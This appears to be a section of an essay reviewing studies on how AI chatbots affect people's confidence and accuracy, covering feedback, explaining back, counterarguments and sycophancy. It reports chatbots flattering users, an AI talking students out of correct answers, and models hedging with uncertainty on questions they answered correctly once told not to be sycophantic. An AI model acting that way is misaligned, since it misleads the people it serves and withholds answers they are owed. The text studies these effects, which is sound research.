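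People can also come up with the opposing case themselves. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 241 people predicted strangers' incomes without AI. Before rating their confidence, one group had to name features of the person that pointed to the opposite prediction, and the most likely reason their own prediction might be wrong. They were more accurate and better calibrated than people who just made predictions, who had the worst calibration of any group. But they also found the task more demanding and were less inclined to think their confidence was appropriate.

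A third group could bet on each prediction. Their accuracy improved too, but their calibration did not differ significantly from that of people who only made predictions. Being ready to bet on an answer may therefore be a poor way to check whether one's confidence in it is justified.

There is better evidence that counterarguments can weaken a firm belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that talking with an AI that gave counterevidence reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 10.7 points even among people with low trust in AI. The reduction was smaller among people who had found earlier counterarguments unconvincing. But most conspiracy theories are false, so these experiments can't show whether an AI arguing just as hard against a true belief would weaken it as much.

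Asking several AIs is another way to look for disagreement. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people's average confidence rose by 0.40 to 0.51 points across three tasks when a panel of AI advisers was unanimous, and fell by 0.21 to 0.23 when it was split. The results do not separate people who were right from people who were wrong. Because different models often make the same mistakes, a unanimous panel may raise confidence more than it should.

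Examples that do not depend on the user's guess can also help, as the random sequences did in the number game. The researchers could have the chatbot draw even numbers because they knew the rule. A user with a real question doesn't know the rule, so the best they can do is ask about a broader category. For instance, the manufacturer who believes in television commercials could ask how a range of advertising campaigns turned out, without saying which kind they expect to succeed.

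### Explaining the answer back

People can check whether they understand an answer by closing the chat and trying to explain it in their own words. The other remedies don't test this.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested four chatbots on 85 people, mostly students. Each participant used one chatbot to learn about an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. The first was a standard chatbot. The second asked users to explain its answers back, commented on their explanations, and could ask them to try again. The third offered counterarguments and common misconceptions, and the fourth gave hints before revealing a solution. After each task, participants rated their understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

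| Chatbot | Main result |
|---|---|
| Standard | High ratings of understanding, but the least learning |
| Explaining back | Closest match between ratings and actual understanding, but more mental effort |
| Hints | Most learning, without a matching rise in frustration |

Participants judged their understanding best when they explained the material back to the chatbot, but hints improved their understanding most. Each chatbot was tested with only about 20 people, so the ranking could change in a larger study. The chatbot also commented on the explanations, so participants may have learned from its comments what they had misunderstood.

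The experiment measured how well people felt they understood and how well they did, but not their confidence in individual answers. Explaining may make people more modest about everything, as in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues. Trying to explain is more informative than a drop in people's rating of their own understanding, because it shows which step they can't explain.

### Scoring answers along the way

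Feedback lets people compare their confidence with their results. One group in *Are You Really Sure?* made 20 practice predictions and, after each, learned the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident. They then saw a summary of their confidence and accuracy. On the next 20 predictions, made without feedback, they were more accurate and better calibrated than people who had received none. The feedback didn't make the task more demanding, unlike imagining the opposite.

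In *Are You Really Sure?*, the comparison group did not make the extra practice predictions, so the practice may have taught participants about incomes as well as about their own confidence. The paper measured calibration error, which can fall if people lower their confidence equally on every answer, so the improvement doesn't show that participants became better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

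Another experiment with 117 people added an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. People who had received feedback were again better calibrated in their first answers and more accurate in their final ones. They rejected good advice less often, but did not accept bad advice significantly less often.

When participants with better-calibrated confidence disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but they made more errors than the other group when the AI was confident but wrong, or right but unsure. Better calibration is therefore a weaker defence against a chatbot that sounds sure of everything.

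Feedback can also change people's answers without clearly changing how sure they are. This happened in Shaw and Nave's experiment, which combined feedback with payment for correct answers.

Paying people for accuracy may help them admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer. When there was no reward for accuracy, those who received wrong AI advice almost never declined. They were more confident than people without AI but right only about a third as often. They also gave fewer right answers in total, so the advice must have caused some people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Rewarding accuracy made people override the AI more often, which partly corrected the problem.

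Outside experiments, people can compare their confidence with their accuracy by writing down an answer and the probability that it is right before they ask a chatbot, then later checking whether it was right. This only works for questions whose answers eventually become known.

### When the assistant disagrees too much

A chatbot that always disagrees gives its users no more information than one that always agrees, because it objects whether they are right or wrong. It can also harm their accuracy more, because it can lead them to abandon correct answers, while people rarely change an answer when an AI agrees with it.

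Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them. Suppose someone is right on 60% of two-option questions and, when contradicted, switches answers at that rate whether or not they are right. A chatbot that always disagreed would make them abandon a right answer on about 27% of all questions and correct a wrong one on about 18%. Their accuracy would fall from 60% to about 51%, while constant agreement would leave it at 60%.

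People who kept their diagnosis also became less confident on average. This would be an improvement only for those who were wrong, and would make things worse for the rest. The diagnoses weren't scored, so nobody can tell who was right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provides the best evidence about people who were right. In its experiments, an AI argued against students who were sure of a right answer and persuaded between 21% and 67% of them to change their minds. The rate was highest when feedback had shown that the AI was right in earlier conversations. These figures don't show how much confidence the other students lost.

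Instructions against sycophancy can lead models to express uncertainty instead of giving correct answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested such an instruction on prompts in which the user stated a wrong belief. In some settings, it reduced the rate at which models abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without step-by-step reasoning, they also responded with uncertainty to more than a fifth of the prompts they had answered correctly without the instruction. Reasoning made this less frequent.

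*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable, because it may no longer change its answer when a user gives it a good reason to. Both papers studied model outputs, so they do not show how much confidence a user with a correct view would lose.

A remedy does little if people stop using it, so their reactions matter too. In Naveed and Fain's study, users found the objective chatbot less respectful than the default. But users don't always want more agreement, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the default.

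The less sycophantic chatbot in the experiment by Bo and colleagues comes closest to correcting mistakes while leaving right answers alone. But a model with access to the solutions guided when it disagreed.
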